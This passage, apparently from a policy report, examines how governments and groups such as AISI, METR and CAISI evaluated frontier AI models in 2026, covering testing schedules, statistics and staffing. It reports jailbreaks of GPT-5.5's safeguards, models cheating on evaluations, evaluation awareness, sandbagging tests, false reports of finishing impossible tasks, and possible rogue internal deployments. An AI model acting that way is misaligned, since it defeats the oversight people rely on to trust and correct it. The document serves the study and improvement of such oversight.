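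The margins of error were wide. AISI gave GPT-5.5's five-attempt score as 90.5 per cent, plus or minus 12.9 points, and the previous model GPT-5.4's as 71.4 per cent, plus or minus 19.8 points. These scores are consistent with 19 and 15 successes on a set of 21 tasks. If so, one task would change the score by almost five points. AISI judged GPT-5.5 the strongest model it had tested on such tasks, but said the difference was within the margin of error.

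GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step network in one of ten attempts. GPT-5.4 had never completed it, and the best result for any model was three in ten. One success shows that the model can complete the network, but ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, and the result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.3 to 45 per cent. AISI concluded that the model might be able to attack a small, poorly defended network from start to finish without human help. It added that the range lacked many features of real networks, including defensive software. The model also failed on a second range, which simulated an industrial control system.

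Other outsiders tested GPT-5.5's hacking ability using different methods. CAISI's experts probed the model by hand and saw only a marginal improvement over GPT-5.3-Codex. Irregular, a security company, thought the model would significantly help novices and moderately skilled attackers, but doubted that this would carry over fully to real operations, partly because the model was poor at avoiding detection. These judgements are compatible, but each alone gives a different impression of the model. An evaluator with 30 days should have time for both automated tasks and expert probing.

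### Attacking the safeguards

Testing the version with fewer refusals shows what someone could do if the safeguards failed. To find out how easily the safeguards fail, testers attack the version customers will use, looking for a jailbreak, which is a way of phrasing or structuring requests that gets past them. The most serious kind is a universal jailbreak, which works across a whole category of harmful requests.

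AISI's experts found a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours. It got the model to answer every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied for the test, including in long sessions where the model worked as an agent. OpenAI then made several changes to the safeguards before launch. But the version it gave AISI for the retest had a configuration problem, so AISI could not verify that the final safeguards worked.

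AISI's test therefore changed the product before release, but the public had to take OpenAI's word that the repair worked. OpenAI reported that the final version blocked all the verified high-severity jailbreaks that other outside testers had found in separate campaigns. That is useful evidence, but only about attacks OpenAI already knew of. There was no evidence from a new attempt by AISI's testers, who had needed only six hours the first time.

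OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 to refuse harmful requests. It also used a fast filter to pick out conversations about cybersecurity and a slower model to decide whether to block the answers. In OpenAI's biological tests, persistent experts got GPT-5.5 to give harmful answers, but the system around it identified the serious cases.

Recording how long it took to jailbreak a system is more informative than recording only whether it could be done. AISI says in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, so a pass-or-fail test would give every developer the same result. But for certain kinds of request, two models released six months apart differed by a factor of 40 in the expert effort needed to jailbreak them. Hours of expert effort may become a less useful measure as attacks are automated. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique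 that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

### Checking the results with the developer

Before trusting any score, evaluators have to read the transcripts, the records of what the model did. A model may have passed a task by cheating. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model may also have failed only because a tool crashed or the task was impossible. No team can read every transcript, so evaluators use AI models to search them and people to check a sample.

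Anthropic's search for incidents shows how this can go wrong. The company first used AI agents to scan about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests in which it believed the model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. The scan missed other transcripts involving internet access, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic discovered these transcripts in August while assembling material that METR had requested, so the request helped before METR had read anything. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

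The developer should then see a draft so that it can correct factual errors, but it might also soften the conclusions. METR addressed this risk in its March 2026 review of Anthropic's report on possible sabotage by Opus 4.6. It published two documents, one on the report's 11 February version and one on a revision it received on 3 March, with an appendix on the differences, so readers could see what the exchange had changed. It did the same in its May 2026 review of another Anthropic report. By contrast, when METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1, it drafted a summary that Anthropic could edit, then approved the final text. METR disclosed this arrangement, but readers can't tell what the first draft contained.

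The final report should include the exact version tested and the access, tools and token limits the evaluator had. It should also give the number of runs behind each figure and list what the developer removed. Without these details, another evaluator couldn't repeat the work or judge whether the result still applies.

### Thirty days or five

The stages overlap, since one group can attack the safeguards while another is still eliciting the model's capabilities. The example below divides a cyber evaluation into stages and assumes that the tasks and the contract are ready on the first day.

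| Stage | With 30 days | With five days |
|---|---|---|
| Check the delivery | Days 1–2: confirm versions, settings and filters; rerun tasks with known scores | A few hours; faults may go unnoticed |
| Elicit and measure | Days 3–13: several set-ups and token limits, many repeats, expert probing | One ready-made set-up, few repeats |
| Attack safeguards | Days 4–15: several experts, each layer separately | Two days on the complete system |
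| Analyse | Days 8–19: people read samples and all surprising results | Automated grading with spot checks |
| Fix and retest | Days 16–25: the developer repairs, the evaluator attacks again | The developer repairs after testing ends |
| Correct and report | Days 24–30: written comments, full report | A short summary for the system card |

The retest is the step most easily dropped, because it comes last and depends on the developer finishing its repairs in time. It is also the step that shows the public whether the evaluation made the product safer. A sensible contract would reserve days for it and require the developer to postpone the launch if the repaired version arrives late.

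An evaluator with less time also relies more on what the developer tells it. METR had ten business days with Mythos 5.1 and could see the model's written reasoning. It ran a few tests, including an open-ended research task and a contest to train a small language model quickly, but it based its assessment mainly on information from Anthropic and on what it already knew about earlier models and trends. Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee who tracks how well AI can do AI research. Relying on this information was reasonable, since METR could hardly have reproduced 212 benchmarks in ten days, but it means the assessment was partly a check on whether Anthropic's account was coherent.

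### What METR found in 2026

In the system card that covered Mythos 5.1, Anthropic said METR's findings were consistent with its own view that the model's ability to speed up AI research was in line with current trends. METR's test therefore gave the company no reason to change the release. In the same card, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", because of the accidents in cyber tests rather than METR's planned evaluation.

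METR's most ambitious exercise took place at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March. Besides the questionnaires already described, METR had access to the most capable models the four companies were using internally. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that the companies' internal agents plausibly had both the ability and a motive to begin a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents operate by themselves without any human knowing. This was a cautious claim, but it looked less hypothetical after the Hugging Face break-in in July. METR had tied the exercise to a period rather than a product, so there was no launch for it to change.

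In October METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment had been low as of July (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers ran no tests and worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the Risk Report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models weren't capable enough to do such harm, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment, and they weren't confident that methods like the report's would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples missing from the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have supposed.

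That last finding shows the value of reading a company's private evidence, even in what METR called a relatively lightweight review. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. METR had evaluated Mythos 5, one of the models the review covered, in June. The review came too late to affect that model's release and could only influence what Anthropic did afterwards.

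METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, covered another section of the same report and this time drew on extensive non-public data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Greater access had let METR question a specific judgement, but it also left METR with more that it couldn't publish. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

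### Tests that stop giving answers

Sometimes an evaluator can't reach the conclusion it was asked for. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, but it couldn't. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had evaluated had solved, and METR said it would need more hard tasks to set a limit from testing alone. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgement on earlier trends and a little extra information from Anthropic, and said a more confident one would require more time, evaluations and information.

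This is called saturation, when a test stops distinguishing between models because they can do nearly all of it. METR had the same problem when it measured Mythos Preview's "time horizon", the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long they would take a human expert. The Decoder reported that the model was the first to score above 16 hours, where the measurements are too unreliable for precise comparisons. METR thought its tasks could still reveal a much more capable model. The obvious remedy is to add longer tasks, but people have to write them and others have to attempt them, and an expert needs a working week to check a 40-hour task even once.

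METR also withheld its agreement when the written case was too weak. In February, Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 or a weaker model posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. After seeing additional non-public material, METR wrote that it did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion (METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*). A new body should have a standard way to report that it finds a safety case unconvincing without concluding that the model is dangerous. If it can only pass or fail a model, it will tend to pass models just because it found no proof of danger.

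Evaluation awareness, where a model recognises that it is being tested, causes a different problem because the test may appear to work. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined a pre-release version of GPT-5.5. In 22.1 per cent of samples, the model wrote something that clearly suggested it thought its alignment was being tested, compared with 17.3 per cent for a version of GPT-5.4 and 11.7 per cent for GPT-5.3-Codex. These figures include only what the models wrote, so the true rate of recognition may be higher.

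In one test, Apollo checked whether GPT-5.5 would sandbag, or deliberately underperform, when given a reason to score below 50 per cent. The model scored 99.6 per cent, but in 52 per cent of those samples it showed signs of recognising an evaluation, and sometimes it named the sandbagging test. It showed no such signs when Apollo removed the incentive. The model may have no tendency to sandbag, or it may have behaved well because it recognised the test, and evaluators can't tell which from the score.

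This problem undermines good results more than bad ones. In another of Apollo's tests, GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had completed an impossible programming task in 29 per cent of samples, compared with 7 per cent for GPT-5.4. If the model was behaving better than it would in ordinary use, it still made these false reports. Apollo nevertheless found no evidence that GPT-5.5 posed a substantially greater risk of catastrophic harm through scheming than earlier models.

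Even when a test is realistic, the model may recognize it from its surroundings. AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sealed test environment and took steps to hide where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who one of the human operators was, and worked out a timeline of some of the institute's research. Evaluators can also read the model's reasoning for signs of deliberate failure. According to its *Progress Report* (2025), METR did this with GPT-5 and concluded that strategic underperformance was unlikely. METR also had OpenAI complete a checklist designed to reveal whether the results might be misleading. These two methods depend on the honesty of the model's written reasoning and of the company's answers, which evaluators can't fully check.

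Developers know about the difficulty. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators METR sent to OpenAI, argues in a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. Cotra also argues that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks. For now, then, an outside evaluator can say much more about a model's capabilities than about how it will choose to behave.

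Even a sound evaluation result can become outdated. After AISI published its pre-deployment test of Mythos Preview, it received a newer checkpoint of the model. AISI reported that this version did better and was the first to complete both of AISI's cyber ranges. Anyone who relied on the earlier result would have underestimated the newer version, which had the same name. New tools or a larger token budget can have the same effect without any change to the model. An evaluator could rerun a short set of tests after every significant change and reserve the full month of testing for new models.

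### What a clean result can prove

Suppose an evaluator tests a model 60 times in a situation where it could attack an outside system without permission, and never sees an attack. If the runs are independent, the evaluator can conclude with 95% confidence only that the model would attack in less than about 5% of such runs.

If the true rate of misbehaviour is *p*, the chance that one run is clean is 1 − *p*, and the chance that 60 independent runs are all clean is (1 − *p*)^60. The upper limit at 95 per cent confidence is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent. Solving (1 − *p*)^60 = 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60), or about 4.9 per cent. If the model misbehaved in one run out of 21, an evaluator would still see 60 clean runs about one time in twenty. Dividing three by the number of clean runs gives approximately the same limit.

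| Clean runs, with no failures | Highest true rate still allowed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

A model that misbehaves in 1 in 10,000 such tasks would do so about 100 times in a million. An evaluator with 60 runs would have only a 0.6 per cent chance of seeing a case. Ruling out that rate takes about 30,000 runs without misbehaviour, or 1,000 a day for the whole 30-day window. At AISI's limit of 100 million tokens for each attempt on a range, those runs could use three trillion tokens. If the model misbehaved once, the evaluator would need about 47,000 runs in total, with no second case, to rule out the same rate.

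The calculation assumes that the runs are independent. If the evaluator used six scenarios ten times each, and the model's behaviour depended entirely on the scenario, there would be only six independent observations. With no failures in those six, the upper limit on the failure rate across scenarios of that kind would be 39 per cent. The calculation also assumes that the evaluator notices every failure. If its grading misses half of them, the limit for 60 runs doubles to almost 10 per cent. Finally, the calculation assumes that the model, its tools and its instructions stay the same throughout, since otherwise the runs measure several different systems.

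The most important assumption is that the test resembles real use. Whether evaluators do 60 runs or 30,000, they can put an upper limit on the failure rate only for situations like those in the test. A model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, and customers will use it in situations the evaluators never thought of. More runs solve neither problem. A hundred varied, realistic scenarios may therefore be more useful than thousands of repetitions of one, even though the number in the report will look less impressive.

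The assumption is even weaker for misuse, because an attacker doesn't send requests at random. A safeguard might block 30,000 harmful requests in a row and still fail nearly every time against one method that someone worked hard to find. How long skilled people spent trying to break a safeguard, and how far they got, is better evidence than a failure rate. GPT-5.5's safeguards lasted six hours, which a count of blocked requests would not have shown.

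## Staffing the body with machine-learning researchers

A safeguard that survives a month of attacks is reassuring only if the attackers were skilled, and few people have the necessary skills. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, expect talent to be the scarcest resource for a new American evaluator, because so much expertise has moved into private companies. Vinh Nguyen and Elham Tabassi have seen the shortage from inside government, he as chief AI officer of the National Security Agency and she as chief AI adviser at NIST.

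### The skills and what each is for

Research engineers do most of the technical work. They handle elicitation and any further training of the model, and write the software that runs thousands of attempts. In an advert for its agent-security team, CAISI accepted experience in any of three fields: building software that trains or evaluates models, research on machine learning (including ways of attacking it), or cybersecurity. A degree did not count towards the requirement.

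Specialists in cyber and biological risk judge whether a test result would matter outside the test. CAISI's cyber staff compare what models do with the methods of real attackers, from finding a flaw to writing code that exploits it. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (*The New York Times*, 2026) gives an eyewitness account of four AISI experts getting a chatbot to produce instructions for making anthrax. They bombarded the model with automated prompts, which is a machine-learning skill, but only someone with a background in microbiology could tell whether the instructions would work.

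Measurement statisticians decide how many runs a test needs and whether two scores really differ. They also check the graders. NIST's December 2025 job advert, *Apply on USAJobs*, sought a scientist to evaluate automated scoring and other evaluation methods. Social scientists run the experiments that involve people, such as uplift trials or AISI's 2025 study of how far chatbots can change political opinions. The AI Policy and Governance Working Group's *Recommendations to the US Department of Commerce (NTIA)* (2023) urged the government to hire social scientists alongside computer scientists.

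An evaluator also needs security staff. According to Nguyen and colleagues, a body with early access to every frontier model would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. In summer 2026, METR advertised for a *Platform Engineer, Application Security* at higher pay than it was offering the people who run its evaluations.

Inspecting a company takes further skills. The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act, began recruiting for its enforcement team in July 2026. The Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) asks for auditors, lawyers and paralegals as well as engineers, and for operations staff to track each company's correspondence and flag inconsistencies or missed deadlines. Someone also has to keep the technical work on schedule. The AI Security Institute's *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* says the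 manager need not be a machine-learning researcher, but must understand the work well enough to challenge the researchers. If the body hired only researchers, they would soon have to do all these jobs themselves, and would do them badly.

### Staff, budgets and pay

AISI has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and priority access to publicly owned computing worth over £1.5 billion. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promises it an additional £120 million.

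Its American counterpart, CAISI, is much smaller. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* counts about $15 million for 2026 by including half of a two-year loan. It also reports that AISI has more than three times as many staff, which suggests CAISI has a few dozen. One draft bill would authorise $100 million for the centre, but the bill a House committee took up in June would provide only $20 million.

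The EU AI Office has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The others work on areas from banned uses of AI to support for European companies, so the total overstates the office's capacity to test models. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gives a more useful figure of 71 people in the safety and compliance units together, with about 40 more posts expected in 2027.

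As a non-profit, METR can set its own pay, and its *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* shows how much difference that makes. The European figures below come from Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, which describes job adverts from around 2025.

| Employer and post | Advertised yearly pay | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, most posts, 2026 | £65,000–£145,000 (about $87,000–$195,000) | Security clearance, normally with five years' residence in Britain |
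| CAISI, research scientist, 2025 | $120,579–$195,200 | US citizens only |
| EU AI Office, various posts, around 2025 | $55,000–$120,000, lightly taxed | EU citizens only |
| METR, running evaluations, 2026 | $286,000–$503,000 | On site in Berkeley, California |
| METR, application security, 2026 | $328,000–$579,000 | On site in Berkeley, California |

Developers pay more than any of these bodies. Many of AISI's staff turned down packages worth millions of dollars, according to The New York Times. METR says on its *Careers* page that its base salaries are competitive with those at top AI companies, so company shares, which a non-profit can't offer, probably account for much of the remaining gap. Pay has also been rising quickly. In an advert from about 2023, METR offered $158,000 to $276,000, a little over half of what it now pays people to run evaluations.

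### Ways to close the gap

Governments have tried to get around their own pay and hiring rules. AISI adds a technical allowance to civil-service salaries, which at its top advertised grade is £70,395 on a base of £74,605. In the United States, a direct-hire authority lets NIST recruit for occupations with a severe shortage of candidates without ranking applicants or giving preference to veterans, but much of the usual process remains. CAISI's advert warned applicants that only the first two pages of a résumé would be read, that they would have to pass a drug test, and that they might face a one-year trial, after which they would lose the job unless the government certified in writing that keeping them was in the public interest. A researcher with an offer from a developer has little reason to accept that uncertainty.

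The European process is slower. Applicants must register in a recruitment database and may have to take a multiple-choice test. The European Commission can also postpone or cancel posts if the budget changes. Someone who applied in summer 2026 might not start until late 2027. When Transformer looked at the office around 2025, it had hired some well-regarded researchers but still had no head of its safety unit or lead scientific adviser.

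Security clearance adds another delay, during which a candidate can take a different job. The AI Security Institute sponsors applicants through the process but appoints them only if they pass. It normally expects five years' residence in Britain but seems to make exceptions, since the leader of its red team (the group that attacks models' safeguards) is a 25-year-old American who studied at Harvard. The American and European citizenship rules exclude much of an international field. A new body could reduce the delay by vetting people before it has posts for them, and by keeping some work outside the secure part of the organisation.

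Fixed terms make it easier to attract people who don't want a career in government. Some AISI staff describe their time there as a "tour of duty". CAISI's advert allowed extensions of up to four years, and the EU offers one-year contracts that it can extend to a total of six. But people leave just as they become most useful. If staff stay for three years on average and take six months to learn the work, the body loses a sixth of its capacity to training. It would need 78 employees to do the work of 65 fully trained ones.

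Secondment, in which another employer lends someone temporarily, avoids a permanent move. AISI accepts secondees, and NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* mentions arrangements for guest researchers. A university or intelligence agency can lend people without much conflict of interest, but it will want them back. A developer can lend people who know more about frontier models, but they shouldn't help judge their own employer or see a competitor's secrets. They could more safely work on general testing software that every evaluator uses.

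Nguyen and colleagues also recommend scholarships tied to service, in which the government pays for a student's training and the graduate then works for the government for a set time. American intelligence agencies use such schemes to compete with private pay. The money goes further because it reaches people before developers make them offers. But a student who starts a doctorate now won't be available for years, and will need experienced colleagues to learn from. Scholarships can therefore help staff the body in the 2030s, but it will have to find its first researchers elsewhere.

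Early access to models is one of the few ways an evaluator can attract researchers at almost no cost. AISI promises recruits pre-release access to several frontier models, plenty of computing power and freedom from product deadlines. This is a big improvement for an academic, but someone already at a developer would see several companies' models and know less about each, because developers don't tell AISI's researchers how they train their models. Access also depends on the developers' goodwill, so a company that withdrew it would damage the evaluator's recruitment as well as its tests.

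Researchers usually want to publish, too. In June 2026 the Trump administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments, according to Transformer. AISI publishes much more but shares a lot of its work only with selected companies and agencies. Some secrecy is unavoidable when the subject is how to make a weapon, but a body that lets its staff publish their methods would still find it easier to hire than one that publishes nothing.

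None of these measures makes up for unstable leadership. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and the centre still had no permanent director in November. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to transfer three more of the centre's senior officials. In an organisation of a few dozen people, a handful of departures can remove much of the knowledge of how to run a test.

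### Moving between evaluators and developers

Evaluators hire from developers because people learn how frontier models work there. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead OpenAI's governance team. Its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The EU AI Office's safety unit hired one person from Google and another from AISI. A ban on recruiting from developers would remove a conflict of interest but also exclude many of the people best able to notice what a company has left out.

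A recruit may own shares in an AI company, and the simplest remedy is to sell them. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, had been an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining. He called the decision "expensive". Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and was approaching $900 billion by May 2026. CAISI's job advert required staff to declare their financial interests within 30 days of starting and every year afterwards. Disclosure costs the employee less than selling, but it only helps if someone then keeps them away from work involving that company.

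Future jobs are harder to deal with, because an evaluator who hopes to work for a developer may go easy on it even without owning shares in it. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the British prime minister, took a global lobbying role with Anthropic while planning to remain chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, called this a clear conflict of interest. She asked the government whether some conflicts are too serious to manage by having the person step aside from particular decisions. Clifford's public post was not in model testing, but an evaluation body would need to answer the same question before any of its staff made a similar move.

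The usual remedy is a cooling-off period, which Charnock and colleagues recommend writing into evaluators' contracts. This makes recruitment harder. Someone who spends two years at AISI on £145,000 and then a third year without work has averaged less than £97,000 a year over the three years, and has missed a year in a field where that matters a great deal. The evaluator could pay people while they wait. If a body of 65 lost a third of its staff each year, all to developers, this would cost about £3 million a year at that salary.

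A narrower, cheaper rule would keep recruits off assessments of their former employers, and require a paid break only for staff joining a company whose models or secrets they had recently examined. Staff could still move freely to universities, other evaluators or most of the rest of the industry. Nguyen and colleagues want conflict rules and stable careers to make evaluation a profession in its own right. Rules alone won't achieve that if staff always have to join a developer to be promoted.

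### How many people it would take

Suppose, for illustration, that six frontier developers each release four models a year, and that each evaluation takes 20 people six weeks, including preparation and the report. The work comes to 6 × 4 × 20 × 6 = 2,880 person-weeks a year. If each employee works 44 weeks a year, after holidays, illness and training, the body needs about 65 full-time staff.

A team of 20 might consist of eight research engineers, four cyber or biology specialists, two engineers who run the test environments, two statisticians, a social scientist, a security specialist, an auditor and a programme manager. The table changes one part of the calculation at a time.

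| Assumption | Person-weeks of evaluation a year | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2,880 | 65 |
| Two releases a year from each developer | 1,440 | 33 |
| Ten people for three weeks per evaluation | 720 | 16 |
| Ten developers | 4,800 | 109 |
| Staff spend half their time building tests and doing research | 2,880 | 131 |

The last row is probably the most realistic for a body that has to keep up with the technology, because tests saturate and somebody has to write new ones. AISI's roughly 100 technical staff would fall between the starting case and the last row, but they also study subjects such as alignment methods and society's resilience to AI. The two EU units have about as many people as the starting case requires, though one of them works on regulation and compliance. CAISI could staff the case in the third row, or perhaps the second if its employees did no other work.

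An annual average also understates the staff needed in busy periods. In the starting case, an average of nearly three evaluations are under way at once, and about 55 of the 65 employees are available in a typical week, not quite enough for three teams. If releases came at random, three or more evaluations would overlap about half the time. A body able to run four at once would need about 95 staff and would still be short of people about 15 per cent of the time. Rival developers often release models close together, which would make the shortage worse. During a shortage, the body could borrow staff, test some models less thoroughly or ask a developer to wait.

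Twenty people working for six weeks is 120 person-weeks, far more than outsiders spent on site in either of the 2026 pilots. METR's work at Anthropic took three person-weeks, and the OpenAI investigation took fewer than four. Both had narrow subjects, so they aren't evidence that 120 is too many, but they show how far current practice is from a full examination of every release.

Paying for the people is less difficult than finding them. Salaries for 65 employees at the midpoint of METR's range for evaluation staff would total about $26 million a year. CAISI's entire $10 million budget would cover about 25 of those salaries and leave nothing for computing, but $26 million is less than a third of AISI's budget. Raising 65 AISI staff from its top advertised salary to METR's midpoint would cost roughly £10 million a year, so the obstacle in Britain seems to be public-sector pay rules more than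 the total cost. Even METR's midpoint is well short of a multimillion-dollar package.

### Whether the best people will always be elsewhere

Even a well-paid evaluator might never match the developers' best researchers. It could then miss whatever the developers chose not to mention about systems they understand better. But a few of the strongest researchers do leave developers. Paul Christiano, who once led model alignment at OpenAI, was CAISI's head of AI safety when Transformer described the centre in July 2026 as having some of the strongest technical talent in Washington.

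Evaluating an AI system can also take fewer people than building one, because a developer's staff have to make thousands of things work, while an attacker has to find only one that doesn't. This is why AISI's small red team could break GPT-5.5's safeguards in hours, and one METR employee found flaws in Anthropic's monitoring that Anthropic's own staff had missed. The advantage disappears when the evaluator has to show that no serious flaw exists, so a small team is much better placed to disprove a company's safety claims than to certify them.

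An evaluation body needs enough researchers as well as talented ones. According to Transformer, the documents that accompanied OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models listed several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. Developers choose what goes into those documents, so the comparison isn't a fair test of the two bodies. Still, it suggests that a few excellent researchers with little money and no settled leadership will find less than a larger, well-funded group with settled leadership.

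An evaluator doesn't have to know everything a developer knows if it can make the developer explain. The EU AI Office can demand information and documents from companies, order them to correct problems, and fine them. Charnock and colleagues suggest that, under a voluntary agreement, the company appoint a liaison to find the right people and records for the evaluators. Nguyen and colleagues propose that companies lend engineers to build testing tools that all evaluators could share, while people with no industry funding define what counts as safe. The evaluator would still need a few researchers as good as the developer's own to know which questions to ask and to recognise evasive answers.

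AI can do some of the remaining work, such as writing test code, trying large numbers of attacks and reading transcripts. If it took over half of the 2,880 person-weeks, and checking its work took people a quarter of the time saved, the starting case would need about 41 staff instead of 65. But the AI agents that METR used in its OpenAI investigation were often unreliable. The more checking people have to do, the smaller the saving, and there is none if they have to redo everything. An evaluator can reduce the risk of errors by using models from different developers and giving them planted errors to find. It should also have people read the evidence for every serious finding and a random sample of the cases where the AI found nothing.

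## Placing the evaluator inside government

The researchers' employer strongly influences what they can demand from a developer and what they can tell the public. A government can give its own researchers legal powers and secret intelligence that no private body has. It can also dismiss their director and stop them from publishing, and the United States did both in 2026.

### What a government can offer

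METR can't test an unreleased model if the developer refuses. A legislature can require the developer to give officials access, and fine it if it doesn't. But a government evaluator has these powers only if legislators grant them, and so far the British and American evaluators have needed developers' permission.

Governments also know things about threats that they can't share widely. An intelligence agency may know what kinds of software flaw foreign hackers are looking for, or at which step groups trying to produce a nerve agent have failed. Testers who know this can focus on the help that would matter most to an attacker, and can recognise a dangerous answer that looks harmless to others. A private evaluator can hire people with security clearances, but officials still decide what those people may see.

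Public funding removes one conflict of interest, because a developer can't take its business to a gentler evaluator. But governments have other conflicts, because they want to attract AI investment, stay ahead of rival countries and use the models themselves. An agency waiting to use a model has a reason to hope it passes. On 5 June 2026, three days after ordering new tests of advanced models, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI and national security. It told the agencies concerned to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their own staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress.

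A government evaluator also ultimately answers to people whom voters can remove. Legislators can question its head and cut its budget, and citizens can request its documents. The public has no comparable power over a non-profit such as METR. But legislators and citizens need information to use these powers well. According to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, Congress began asking in August why the American centre had suddenly stopped publishing its findings. The centre was still not publishing in November.

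### Three evaluators with different powers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests models, studies how to make them safer and advises ministers. Ministers created it in 2023 without an Act of Parliament. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, promised a bill that would make developers' voluntary testing commitments legally binding and turn the institute into a body at arm's length from ministers. Two years later it still appears to have no basis in statute and no power to make developers submit models for testing. Ministers can therefore redirect it without legislation, as they did in 2025 when they renamed it and shifted its public emphasis towards national security and crime.

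The European Union's AI Office has the strongest powers of the three. It is part of the European Commission, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, those that can do many different tasks. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and the Commission can add others. Developers of all these models must test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

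These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. Under Article 92 of the Act, the Commission can evaluate a model itself when it can't tell from a developer's documents whether the developer is complying, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk, especially after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, through the developer's interface or by other technical means, and can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation. It can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

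Even so, the Act doesn't require developers to get permission before releasing a general-purpose model. They evaluate their own models, and the Commission steps in when it has grounds to. That makes the AI Office more like an inspector who can arrive at any time than like the approval agency Tutt proposed. The Office is also subject to politics, because it is part of the Commission, the EU's executive, which wants a larger European AI industry as well as a safe one.

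CAISI, the American centre, belongs to NIST, which has little history of enforcement. The government founded it by departmental announcement, and Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) described the original institute as "established on a temporary basis". The institute's first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, gave it access to major new models before and after release. That November it published an evaluation of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, covering biology, hacking, software development and safeguards. The testers got past the safeguards using jailbreaks that were already public. Its evaluation of OpenAI's o1 came out in December, 13 days after the full model did. Both evaluations compared the new model with earlier ones, but the one for o1 came too late to help anyone decide whether to start using it.

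| | AISI | EU AI Office | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Research risks and safeguards; advise government | Supervise and enforce rules for general-purpose models | Test models; write voluntary guidance; act as industry's contact |
| Legal basis | Ministers' decision | AI Act of 2024 | Departmental decision, within NIST |
| Access | By agreement, often before release | By agreement or legal demand | By agreement, before and after release |
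| If a developer refuses | No penalty | Fine, or an order affecting the model | No penalty that the centre can impose |
| Publication | Selective, but frequent | No duty to publish evaluations; trade secrets protected | Stopped in June 2026 |

AISI has the best record of testing models before release, even though it has no legal powers. It found the jailbreak in GPT-5.5 because OpenAI gave it access to the model, partly because OpenAI valued its experts' help. The EU's powers are only a few months old, and its AI Office has had trouble filling senior posts. To be useful quickly, a new body therefore needs expertise before it needs legal powers. Legal powers matter most later, when a developer has something to hide or no longer wants the tests.

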